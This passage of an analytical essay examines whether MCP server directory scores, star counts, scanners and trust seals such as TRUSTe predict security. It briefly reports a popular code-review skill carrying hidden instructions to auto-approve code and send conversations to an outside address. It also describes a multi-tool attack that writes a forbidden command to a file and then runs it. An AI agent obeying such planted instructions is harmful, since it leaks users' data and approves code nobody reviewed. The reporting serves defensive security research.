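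These are reconstructions, and at least one must be wrong. SkillsMP marks several of its own entries as unknown. In *Your MCP Server Scores 60/100 on Smithery*, Perez describes a server with a score of 100, which would be impossible if the maximum were 90. Perez's sample configuration also requires an API key, with no warning that this lowers the score.

The size of the penalty depends on which guide is right. If the two items exclude each other, a developer who makes the key compulsory loses 5 points, scoring 10 instead of 15. If they add up, the developer loses 15, scoring 10 instead of 25. Either loss may be hard to notice, because SkillsMP reports that the score can swing between 48 and 83 when the same server is published twice. Smithery's scanner times out if a server responds slowly, and features it does not detect get no points.

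Smithery's documentation neither confirms nor rules out the 15 points. Its *Session Configuration* advises developers to "keep required fields minimal" and allows every field to be optional, but its sample configuration requires an API key. The advice appears among tips on designing a clear form, and Smithery gives no security reason for it. The mcp.directory guide also recommends optional settings as "better UX and higher points".

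A server can keep its login and still appear on Smithery. Smithery asks the owner to sign in so that the scan can finish, but an owner who prefers not to can publish a static file that lists the tools.

One piece of Smithery's advice does offer developers a less safe option. Cloudflare's bot protection, which some servers use, can block the scanner. Smithery suggests several remedies, including letting its own addresses through, paying for a plan that allows exceptions, and turning the protection off, which it warns "disables bot protection for all traffic". A developer in a hurry might well turn it off, although the static file would get the server listed without any change to the protection.

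### Servers that stopped asking for a key at startup

Several developers have documented what they changed so that Smithery could list their tools. Microsoft 365 Core MCP Server's *Lazy Loading Implementation* gives the clearest account. The server manages a company's Microsoft accounts and used to check its credentials when it started. Smithery's scanner had no credentials, so the tools did not appear in its catalogue. After the change, the server starts without credentials and shows more than 40 tools. When an agent calls a tool that needs Microsoft's systems, the server checks the credentials before it requests access.

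Other developers made similar changes. Netlify MCP Server's *Smithery Configuration* removes the access token from the required settings, which lets Smithery detect 24 tools, and checks for the token when an agent runs one. Plugged.in's *Smithery Compatibility Guide* calls the same approach "lazy authentication". Without a key, a visitor can see three of the server's tools but cannot run them. The pocketbase-mcp-server used to stop if its settings were invalid, but its *Smithery Tool Scanning Fix* replaced that check with one that lets the server start and list its tools. CodeRide, whose key is optional on Smithery, runs in what its code calls mock mode when the user doesn't supply one.

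These accounts are the best direct evidence for the fourth premise because they show that developers change how a server handles credentials to suit a directory. They do not show that users became less safe. The developers of the Microsoft, Netlify and Plugged.in servers deferred the credential requirement until an agent calls a tool, rather than removing it, which would let anyone run the tool.

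A missing credential check is riskier for some tools than for others. A Netlify token lets the server act in the user's Netlify account, so even if the server didn't check for the token, Netlify would refuse a request without it. The sales-database tool's server might instead hold the database password itself and use it for every caller. The user's key would then be the only thing keeping strangers out, and a developer who made it optional and never checked it later would open the company's records to anyone who found the server's address.

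A fallback could have the same result by accident. In the mcp.directory sample, if the user leaves the token blank, the server can use one from its own environment. That is harmless on a laptop, where the user put the token there, but on a shared server, a caller without a token might end up using the operator's. The guide doesn't recommend running the sample on a shared server, but the scoring rule it describes wouldn't discourage it.

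Deferring the check also makes mistakes easier. A check at startup covers every tool at once, but a check at call time has to cover each tool that needs it, including tools added later. *Lazy Loading Implementation Complete*, a second account of the Microsoft change, reports that the developer converted 37 tools. Anthropic's guidance on the same technique has the developer list the protected tools by name, and the server requires sign-in when one of them is called. In its example, a product catalogue is public and a customer's orders are private. If the developer left a private tool off the list, anyone could use it.

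### Other reasons to make a key optional

Convenience alone could explain many of these changes, which might otherwise be blamed on scorecards. Anthropic's guidance recommends deferring sign-in even though no score is involved. People like to see what a tool does before they create an account. Swarms, a framework for building agents, advises developers to make the token for a Hugging Face search server optional because the server works anonymously and a missing setting should not crash the agent.

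Templates may explain some of the rest. The Netlify and PocketBase servers come from the same developer, whose account also lists the Microsoft 365 server, so three of the clearest cases may reflect one person's habits. The guides are also written as skills for coding agents to load, so an agent could apply the advice about optional settings to many servers without their owners looking at a score.

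The cases are also a biased sample, because developers who change a server to satisfy Smithery may write a note about it, while those who leave the login alone have no change to note. In one counterexample, PartnerCore (2024), the developer changed the server in December 2024 so that it would not start without a valid key. MCP was only a month old then, so the change is weak evidence of how developers respond to the current scorecards.

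In the Microsoft case, the incentive came from being listed at all rather than from the points. A server whose tools the scanner cannot see loses far more than the 5 or 15 points for optional settings, and that larger loss does not depend on the rule about optional settings. Glama avoids the problem for remote servers by asking their owners for test credentials, which it uses to sign in and read the tool list.

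### Badges, tuning and the 500 top scores

Developers respond to scores when doing so takes little effort. Kukuy (2025), in *Thank you, 100 MCP Server builders!*, reported that 103 of the almost 900 servers in the catalogue had Archestra's badge on their GitHub pages by 9 September 2025. Archestra's documentation score includes a small credit for linking back to the catalogue, so adding the badge can raise the score without improving the server. This fits the definition of manipulation, although Archestra invites it. Glama similarly suggests in its checklist that authors try their own server in the browser to "seed initial usage".

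The SkillsMP guide describes more elaborate tuning. It reports that Smithery measures the share of inputs that have descriptions and that tools with no inputs lower the server's score. It therefore recommends giving such tools a useful optional input. It also tells developers to remove some technical fields from the list of tools when the list is too long for Smithery's scanner. Neither change affects a security setting. Arcade wants developers to respond to ToolBench, which it calls "a forcing function to raise the floor".

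ToolRank's reports seem to show a much larger effect. In *The One-Line Fix That Jumped This MCP Server from 62 to 91*, Honda (2026) reported that 293 of 447 servers scored 85 or more on 1 April. Less than two weeks later, every server on the list scored at least 85.

| Date in 2026 | Servers scored | Scores of 85 or more | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 447 | 293 | 85.5 | 59 |
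| 6 April | 500 | 339 | 86.4 | 72 |
| 12 April | 500 | 500 | 90.9 | 88 |
| 18 May | 500 | 500 | 91.6 | 89 |
| 25 May | 500 | 500 | 91.6 | 90 |

In *500 MCP Servers Scored*, Honda (2026) attributed the jump partly to developers improving their tools under competitive pressure. A more likely explanation is that ToolRank began to list only the top 500 servers. Honda counted 499 servers on 5 April and 500 the next day. The total stayed at 500 through Honda's report of 25 May, while the lowest score kept rising. According to the project's own description, 1,122 servers have tool definitions, more than twice the number listed.

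Limiting the list to 500 servers could produce the result without any improvement. On 1 April, 66% of the scored servers had 85 points or more. If the same share held among all 1,122 servers, about 735 would qualify, more than enough to fill a list of 500. Honda also suggested that the scoring criteria might need refinement, since every server was in the top tier. Even if the rise were real, it would show that developers had written better descriptions. ToolRank doesn't measure security, so nobody could tell from its scores whether access control had suffered.

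### A study that would settle the question

No published study appears to test whether a scorecard caused developers to loosen or neglect security settings. The accounts from individual developers show how they responded to being listed, and Afsar's survey shows the state of the servers at one time. Neither can show what the same developers would have done without the scores.

The most convincing test would be an experiment by a directory. If Smithery does award 15 points for optional settings, it could stop awarding those points to a random half of its servers and tell the owners. After six months, researchers would start each server without credentials and call a harmless tool that ought to require them. A server that starts but rejects the call has deferred the credential check, and one that returns private data has dropped it. The researchers would also compare the permissions each server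 requests with its earlier ones. More dropped checks in the group still eligible for the 15 points would show that the rule makes servers less safe.

Researchers could also study changes that directories have already made. *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)* (punkpeye, 2026) announced Glama's score for tool definitions in April 2026. That score gives security no weight, so if developers neglect what a score leaves out, we would expect them to have rewritten their descriptions afterwards and done less work on access control. Public code histories would let researchers date both kinds of change. Researchers could also study ToolBench's changes in 2026, because Arcade keeps every past score with the version of the rules that produced it.

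Researchers would have trouble finding a comparison group for Glama because it republishes everything in the official registry. They could compare servers whose authors have claimed their Glama page with servers nobody has claimed, but authors who claim a page are probably more diligent to begin with. Researchers would therefore have to check that the two groups were changing at the same rate before April. They would also have to allow for July's new version of the protocol, which gave every developer a reason to revise their code.

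The sample would have to be large because most developers rarely change anything. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that developers rewrote the registry descriptions of only 8.6% of them. If 2% of developers would drop a credential check in six months anyway, and a scoring rule doubled this to 4%, researchers would need about 1,140 servers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if one developer maintained several of the servers, as with the Netlify and PocketBase ones.

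## Whether visible signals predict security

The third premise is that signals visible to outsiders are a poor guide to security. Researchers have tested versions of this premise on companies, open-source packages and agent tools, with conflicting results. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies measured security.

A signal is a good proxy for security only if tools that score better on it have fewer flaws, and if this remains true once developers try to raise their scores, which is the concern behind Goodhart's law. Most studies compare signals and flaws at a single moment, so they can't show whether the relationship would hold once developers target the signal.

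Whether a visible signal still predicts security once a scorecard rewards it depends largely on why the two are linked. Requiring a key keeps strangers out, so a developer who adds this requirement to please a scorecard also makes the tool safer. By contrast, a file explaining how to report a flaw may identify careful teams because they tend to write one, but a careless developer can easily copy it without fixing anything. If a scorecard rewarded the file, careless developers would add it too, and it would no longer distinguish the two groups.

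### Company ratings

Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard grade other companies' security from outside. They look for signs anyone can observe over the internet, such as open ports (points where a machine accepts connections), missing patches, expired certificates and leaked passwords. Insurers use the grades when pricing policies, and large companies use them to vet suppliers.

Some externally visible signals can predict breaches. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) describes a classifier that used 258 external features of an organisation's network, including misconfigured servers and spam sent from its addresses. In tests against more than 1,000 reported incidents, the classifier correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

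Whether that is good enough depends on how the classifier is used. If 10 of 1,000 companies have a breach next year, the classifier would flag 9 of them, along with 99 of the other 990. Only about 8% of the flagged companies would have a breach, but only one of the 892 unflagged companies would, so a flagged company is about 74 times as likely to have one. An insurer with thousands of policies could profit from that difference, but a customer who drops a single supplier over a bad grade will usually drop one that would not have had a breach.

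The organisations in that study had no reason to change their visible signals to suit the classifier, because the research project gave them no public grade. Commercial grades give organisations that reason, and they also vary between graders. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin et al., 2021) compared reports from several rating services and found that they disagreed about the same organisation.

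One likely cause of disagreement is that a rater has to work out which internet addresses belong to a company. A company can make its grade more accurate by getting the rater to remove a server that it sold years ago. But it can also raise its grade by getting the rater to remove a badly patched server that it still runs, even though the server is no better patched than before.

### How OpenSSF Scorecard works

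Researchers can examine open-source projects more closely because the code and its history are public. Scorecard, a tool from the industry group OpenSSF, runs automated checks on a project's repository and gives each check a score from 0 to 10. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, explain how the checks combine into an overall score. It is a weighted average, with these weights:

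- 10 for the one critical check, which looks for dangerous code in automated workflows
- 7.5 for high-risk checks, such as whether someone reviews code before it goes in
- 5 for medium-risk checks, such as whether the project has a security policy
- 2.5 for low-risk checks, such as whether it has a licence

The average leaves out any check that reaches no conclusion. If all 18 checks reach a conclusion, the weights add up to 105, and raising the security-policy check from 0 to 10 adds almost half a point to the overall score. In the version Zahan and colleagues used, that check looked for a file with a particular name.

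OpenSSF describes the checks as heuristics that produce both false positives and false negatives. It also warns that the overall score doesn't show which practices a project follows, since projects can reach the same score in many ways.

### Why studies of Scorecard disagree

Zahan and colleagues expected packages with higher scores to have fewer reported flaws, but found slightly more. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) repeated the analysis on a much larger sample and found fewer reported flaws in higher-scoring packages. Magill (2022), who was a vice president at the security company Sonatype, described its result as favourable in *Report Finds OpenSSF Scorecards Are Highly Effective Measures to Assess Project Security*. *Quantifying the Probability of Flaws in Open Source*, by the security company Veracode, had mixed results.

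| Study | Projects | Measure of security | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahan and colleagues | 2,422 npm and PyPI packages | Flaws ever reported in the package | Each extra point goes with half a flaw more |
| Zahan and Williams | 146,951 npm projects | Flaws open now, including those in dependencies | Higher scores go with fewer flaws |
| Magill | 12,786 Java projects | Whether the project has a known flaw | A model using the checks is right 78% of the time |
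| Veracode | Open-source libraries, many of them in real applications | Known flaws | Some checks go with fewer flaws, others with more |

The two academic studies measured different things. The number of flaws ever reported in a package depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. Packages in the 2022 sample averaged 72 million downloads, which gave many people reason to look. The sample included only packages with at least one reported flaw, so it excluded well-run packages with none. Even in that sample, the score explained only 4% of the variation in flaws.

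A count of open flaws comes closer to what a user needs to know, because it excludes flaws the project has already fixed. Zahan and Williams also compared projects of similar size, age and popularity, and those with above-median scores still had fewer open flaws. But one of Scorecard's checks counts open flaws, and Zahan and Williams seem to have left it in the overall score. If so, the score correlates with the flaw count partly because it includes that count.

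The flaw check gives 10 points to a project with no open flaws and 0 to a project with ten or more. Many npm projects get a result on only about ten of the 18 checks, and the weights of those ten add up to 57.5. For such a project, the flaw check is worth up to 1.3 points of the overall score. About 90% of the projects scored between 0 and 3.6, so 1.3 points could move a project a long way up the ranking.

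The results for individual checks avoid this problem. Active maintenance and branch protection, which stops people from changing the main code without approval, were associated with fewer open flaws, but code review was associated with more. In the matched comparison, projects with higher scores took about 75 days longer to repair vulnerable dependencies, though larger and newer projects with high scores were faster.

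Sonatype's 78% accuracy is less favourable to the checks than it sounds, because a classifier can use a check in either direction. If projects with code review have more known flaws, the classifier can become more accurate by counting code review as a sign of vulnerability. Zahan and Williams similarly criticise sorting projects into vulnerable and not vulnerable, because it hides the direction of each link. Magill reports that code review was the most useful check, but that alone doesn't show that projects with code review are safer. Sonatype also had a commercial interest in the result, because it built its own safety rating from the same model. The rating also used how quickly projects update their dependencies, and it reached 86% accuracy.

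Veracode found that the strongest warning sign was the lack of a tool for updating dependencies. The next three were having a security policy, code review and fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input to make it fail. These are good practices, and Veracode thinks projects that follow them have more known flaws because the practices help people find and report flaws.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

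Suppose one project has 10 flaws and its developers find and disclose 8 of them, while another has 30 and its developers disclose 3. Because of this reporting bias, a count of disclosed flaws makes the first project look nearly three times as bad, although it has a third as many flaws. A scorecard that deducted points for disclosed flaws would also give developers a reason to stop looking for them or to fix them quietly.

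Open and fixed flaws therefore need different treatment, because an open flaw endangers users however it was found, while a fixed one is evidence that somebody was checking. To compare how many flaws projects actually have, researchers need to search each project equally hard, usually by running the same scanner on all of them. This reduces reporting bias, but the scanner's mistakes can then distort the comparison.

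### Stars and flaws in the MCP registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran one scanner on the source code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026. The scanner searched for 31 patterns in eight classes, such as code that accepts connections from anywhere without a login. Kraishan then checked by hand 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing.

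The scanner reported at least one problem in 15.2% of servers and a high-severity problem in 11.1%. The most common was unauthenticated exposure to the network, in 9.57% of servers. Kraishan checked 42 of these exposure findings by hand and confirmed 30, or 71%, so he reduced the estimate to 6.83%. The same correction lowers the figure for all high-severity problems to about 7.6%.

Stars were almost useless for finding the safer servers. The rank correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The most popular tenth of servers did have the lowest rate of high-severity findings, at 7.5%. The rate peaked at 18.6% in the second-least popular tenth, and Kraishan suggests that these servers were visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. However, 7,156 servers had no stars, enough to fill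 the two least popular tenths, so popularity can't explain a difference between them.

Kraishan also estimated what each signal adds when the others stay the same. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and a number below 1 means lower odds of a high-severity finding. Stars, files and age are on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is roughly a 2.7-fold increase.

| Signal | Odds ratio | Distinguishable from no effect? |
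|---|---|---|
| Stars, per log unit | 0.78 | Yes |
| Code files, per log unit | 1.94 | Yes |
| Age of the repository, per log unit | 1.38 | Yes |
| Archived by its owner | 1.52 | Yes |
| Updated in the past 180 days | 1.22 | No |
| Has a licence | 1.01 | No |

Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a security problem are roughly a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers also tend to have more code, which raises the odds. A server with 1,000 stars and 40 files has about the same odds as one with no stars and two files.

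A user who picks a server by its stars gets all of its code, so the raw correlation is usually more relevant than the size-adjusted one. But if large servers had more findings only because the scanner had more text in which to raise false alarms, the adjusted figure would be closer to the truth, and stars would be more useful than the raw correlation suggests. Kraishan included size in the model partly for this reason, but we can't tell from the data whether the extra findings in larger programs are false alarms or real flaws.

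Together, the six signals explain little of the variation in risk between servers. The model's pseudo-R² is 0.050, where 0 means that the signals predict risk no better than assuming the average for every server. Recent updates don't help predict risk, although several scorecards give points for maintenance.

A server's declared connection method was a better predictor. Among servers that declared SSE, an outdated way of connecting over the web, 44% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12% of those using the current method. Only 308 of the scanned servers used SSE, so the signal is useful but rare. It would probably lose its value if a scorecard penalised SSE, since a developer could switch to the current method without adding the missing login.

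### Popular skills had fewer flagged problems

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) seems to contradict the census. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one potentially dangerous pattern in 26.1% of the 31,132 they analysed. The rate was 35.2% for skills from repositories with more than 100 stars and 46.1% for less popular ones.

Both rates exceed the overall 26.1%, which would be impossible if they covered the whole collection. They probably come from a sample of 1,218 skills that deliberately included more of the rare problems and had an overall rate of 38.7%. The gap between popular and unpopular skills may still be real, but neither rate applies to the collection as a whole.

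The two studies' results are more similar than they appear. The skills figures correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.64 for popular skills, and Kraishan found an odds ratio of 0.68 for the most popular tenth of servers compared with the least popular tenth. The near-zero correlation in the census covers every server, including the thousands whose stars differ by only one or two. The median server had one star, so a cutoff of 100 would select servers near the top, where Kraishan also found lower rates.

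The star comparison for skills doesn't adjust for size, and larger skills had more problems, as larger servers did. Many skills can also share one repository and its star count, so a few big repositories could account for much of the gap. The studies also counted different problems. About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as unpinned software or excessive permissions, while Kraishan's popularity model covered only high-severity findings.

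Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger audience offers some protection because more people inspect the code. Popular skills may also come from companies with security staff, in which case gaining stars would not make other skills safer. Either way, the protection is limited, since more than a third of the popular skills had a flagged problem. One code-review skill with 312 stars contained hidden instructions that told the agent to approve certain code automatically and to send parts of its conversations to an outside address.

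The two studies had similar findings on maintenance. Problems appeared in 41.4% of skills updated in the past 90 days and 43.7% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers may use most updates to add features.

### Servers that change after someone checks them

Even an accurate score can go out of date. Of the 8,900 servers in the census with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

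Most of these changes, such as clearer descriptions, are probably harmless. The more worrying ones affected 370 servers, which kept their names but moved to a different web host. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves were malicious. But the protocol would not notify a user who had already installed one of these servers, and neither the registry nor the user's software could distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan could not see changes in what the tools do.

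Silent changes predicted security better than stars did. Servers with at least one silent change had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan attributes both the silent changes and the flaws to disorganised projects, in which case the changes don't cause the flaws.

A scorecard that used this signal could easily spoil it. If it deducted points for silent changes, developers could avoid the penalty by leaving a wrong description uncorrected. Their access controls would be no better, and users would know less about the tool. Warning users when a server moves to a new host would be useful even if the move predicted nothing about the code.

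### How often scanners are right

Scanners analyze the code itself, so a score based on them might predict security better than stars do, but a scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the type of problem. In Kraishan's hand-checked sample, precision (the share of a scanner's findings that are real) ranged from 0.17 to 0.93.

| Problem | Precision | Servers flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
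| Unpinned software package | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Passing a user's token on to another service | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Input that can run commands | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

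A scanner can detect from one line that a package has no fixed version, but judging whether a permission is too broad requires knowing what the tool is for. About three-quarters of the warnings about broad permissions were wrong. A scorecard that deducted points for each of these warnings would mostly penalize developers who had done nothing wrong.

One person made all of these judgments, and each row rests on 42 findings, so the exact figures are uncertain. The scanner may also have missed many problems. Kraishan checked 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real problems in 2 of them. Kraishan treats this as a small miss rate, but the scanner passed roughly 244,000 files. If the 120 are typical, it missed about 4,000 problems, nearly as many as the 4,719 it reported, including false positives. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but there could be many more flaws than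 the corrected figures suggest.

Liu and colleagues had better results with a scanner for skills that combined fixed patterns with a language model. In a test on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled independently, 86.7% of its warnings were correct and it caught 82.5% of the skills with problems. However, across three runs of the language model on the same skills, 5.5% of its verdicts changed, so a developer's score on a scorecard built this way could rise or fall even if the skill stayed the same.

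### Scanners that disagree

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 different MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them running for tests. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. The researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results. Even a correct warning is little help in choosing among servers if it applies to 97% of them.

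*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on the same 100 servers. It counted a report as confirmed only if the researchers could reproduce the harmful effect in a sealed test environment.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which uses fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |
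| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Zha and colleagues both built SCAN-MCP and judged the results, so an outside team should repeat the comparison. The shares may be somewhat too low, because some reports failed only for lack of an account or service the test needed.

The scanners also found different flaws. Of the confirmed flaws that lay within a single tool, SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard both found 27, SCAN-MCP alone found 78, and AI-Infra-Guard alone found 43. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would imply about 270 such flaws in the 100 servers, almost twice the 148 they found between them. The true number is probably lower, because scanners that specialise in different kinds of flaw would overlap little even if together they missed few. A server with a clean result from one scanner could still easily fail another.

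Making a scanner more precise usually makes it miss more real flaws. Without its filters for doubtful reports, SCAN-MCP produced 519 reports, of which Zha and colleagues confirmed 168. The filters raised the share of correct reports from 32% to 83% but also removed reports of 44 real flaws. A security team with time to check every report might prefer the longer list, but a public scorecard needs the shorter one because each false report lowers a developer's score.

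Some flaws appear only when an agent combines tools. In one example from Zha and colleagues, a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deleting files. An attacker can write the forbidden command into a file and then run the file. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 multi-tool attacks, none of which worked with the last tool alone. A scorecard that rates each tool separately could give full marks to every tool in such a server.

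### Powerful tools and mild descriptions

Scanners often flag tools as dangerous merely because they are powerful. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) examined the false alarms of two existing scanners. MCPSafetyScanner often treated a tool's ordinary ability to open files or run programs as evidence of an attack. Part of Cisco AI Defense analysed tools' descriptions instead of their code, so it labelled legitimately powerful tools unsafe.

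False warnings are most common for security tools. Liu and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills. When the researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged skills, about two-thirds looked like legitimate tools, so they lowered their estimate of the share with real problems to 21.4%. SpiderRating, a site that rates MCP servers, reports that 55.5% of its own scanner's warnings were wrong for security-themed servers, compared with 27.0% for other servers.

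Developers can also easily manipulate the score when a scanner reads descriptions. The developer of the sales-database tool could replace "runs any SQL command" with "helps you explore your data" and might get a better score without changing the code. The vaguer description would give users and their agents less warning that the tool can delete records.

Scanners can also miss attacks altogether. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on malicious servers of twelve types, all built for the study. One scanner, mcp-scan, caught only four servers, all with harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious attacks of that kind when it checked 14,353 servers in the registry. On two of the attack types, mcp-scan caught none of ten servers, while the other scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, caught all ten. But only 37% of AI-Infra-Guard's reports on ordinary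 servers were confirmed, so a high detection rate in a laboratory test is not enough to make a scanner suitable for ranking servers.

### What a scanner cannot reach

Source code doesn't show how an operator runs a server. The operator can put a login in front of a server whose code has none, or switch off a login that the code provides. Padilla (2026) therefore argues in *Exposed by Design* for testing live servers. Padilla tested 414 of them in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth.

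That figure is far above Kraishan's 6.83%, but the two measure different things. Padilla counted servers on the public internet that lacked one kind of login, and some of those servers may have used another, such as an API key. Kraishan looked for code that leaves a server open, mostly in servers that people install on their own machines. Neither figure is the share of unsafe servers, because a public weather service without a login would count towards both.

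The way researchers find servers also matters. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, sampled servers from Smithery and the official registry and could reach 76. Of these, 63 required a login before listing their tools. Smithery hosted 53 of the 63 and puts a login in front of the servers it hosts, so many of these logins probably reflect Smithery's default rather than the developer's care.

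The logins also kept Sohail's scanner out of 63 servers. Another six failed to connect properly, and the scanner rated all seven of the remaining servers safe. Seven servers are too few to support a general conclusion, and none of them had the login protection that the 63 had. A scorecard that gave points for a clean scan and none for a server the scanner could not enter would therefore penalise the 63 for requiring logins.

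## Certificates and the firms that seek them

A scanner can grade any server it can reach, whether or not the developer wants a grade, but a certifier assesses only firms that apply, and those firms usually pay the certifier. This makes certificates prone to adverse selection, because the list of holders depends on which firms apply as well as which pass.

### A badge that careless firms want more

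Suppose 1,000 firms publish agent tools and 100 of them are careless about security. A certifier sells a badge for $1,000. Most careful firms have customers who already trust them, so only 90 of the 900 expect the badge to earn back its price, and those 90 apply. Careless firms gain more from looking trustworthy, so 40 of the 100 apply. Careful applicants always pass, so the value of the badge depends on how many careless applicants the certifier rejects.

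| Careless applicants rejected | Careless firms among badge holders | Careless firms among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 130 (31%) | 60 of 870 (7%) |
| Half | 20 of 110 (18%) | 80 of 890 (9%) |
| Three-quarters | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Nine in ten | 4 of 94 (4%) | 96 of 906 (11%) |

Careless firms are four times as likely as careful ones to apply for the badge. If the certifier rejects nobody, a buyer who insists on the badge is more than four times as likely to end up with a careless firm as a buyer who avoids it. Even if the certifier rejects half of the careless applicants, badge holders are still more likely to be careless than other firms. The certifier has to reject more than three-quarters of the careless applicants before the badge is a sign of a more careful firm.

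A higher fee would not solve this, because the firms that gain least from the badge would drop out first, and in this example those are mostly the careful ones.

### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay had one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. The study used TRUSTe's membership list from January 2006 and covered about half a million of the web's most visited sites, according to traffic data from a large American internet provider.

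Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests.

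Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

Certified sites might have done badly only because they were more complicated, since a site with no downloads or sign-up form can hardly fail a test for spyware or junk mail. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or had email sign-up forms. The gap was smaller, so complexity probably explains part of the original difference, but certified sites were still significantly less trustworthy. The published coefficients imply that a certified site in this group was about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as an uncertified one.

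A competing privacy seal, BBBOnline, had a better record. Of its 287 certified sites, 3 (1%) were untrustworthy. The rate for uncertified sites would have produced about seven, but a difference of four sites could be due to chance. Among the more complicated sites, the estimated link between BBBOnline's seal and trustworthiness was negative, which could also be due to chance. The results show no clear adverse selection at BBBOnline, but they are weak evidence that sites with its seal were more trustworthy than uncertified ones.

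Both certifiers charged the sites they certified, and their top fees were similar ($7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnline), so payment alone can't explain the different results. BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaint record, and evaluated them in detail. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and had revoked two certifications in ten years.

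Adverse selection at TRUSTe also seems to have grown over time. Edelman recovered old membership lists and found that 1.8% of the sites certified in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% in January 2006. (The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4%, apparently because it covers all 1,554 members, including hundreds outside the most visited sites.) But Edelman judged every site by its recent behaviour, and some bad sites from 2000 may have closed before SiteAdvisor could test them. That would make the early lists look more trustworthy than they were.

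Edelman suggests that firms kept paying for such a seal because some users learn slowly and others never learn. Otherwise, buyers should eventually have stopped trusting it, and firms would then have stopped paying. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members could profit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. A registry that first gives its badge to famous firms could create the same opportunity.

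### TRUSTe's reply

On its blog, TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also objected to SiteAdvisor as a judge of privacy, because SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy.

A 12% failure rate is compatible with strong adverse selection. In the example above, rejecting 12% of the 130 applicants would remove about 16 firms. Even if all 16 were careless, 24 of the remaining 114 badge holders (21%) would be careless, compared with 9% of the other firms.

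TRUSTe's second point may be true without contradicting Edelman. A site could improve to get the seal and still be worse than the average site without one. The seal would then have done some good, but a user who chose sites by the seal would still choose badly.

The objection to SiteAdvisor is stronger, because SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were judging different things. TRUSTe's rules for the seal did not restrict what software a site offered or how much email it sent, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. This makes the seal less misleading to someone who has read the rules, but Edelman argues that users took it as a general sign of good business practice. If SiteAdvisor were strict in general, the failure rate would also be higher among both certified and uncertified sites. For SiteAdvisor's mistakes to account for the result, about 27 of the 50 failures among certified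 sites would have to be wrong, with no similar mistakes among uncertified sites.

TRUSTe responded about each of the four sites Edelman had named as examples. Two had left the certification program. One was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new program for downloads. TRUSTe had listed the fourth, FunWebProducts, by mistake and had never certified it. Removing that site lowers the untrustworthy share only from 5.4% to 5.3%. In a comment below the post, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that some companies were no longer in the program because Edelman had pointed them out. That is to TRUSTe's credit, but an outsider had found problems that its own checks missed.

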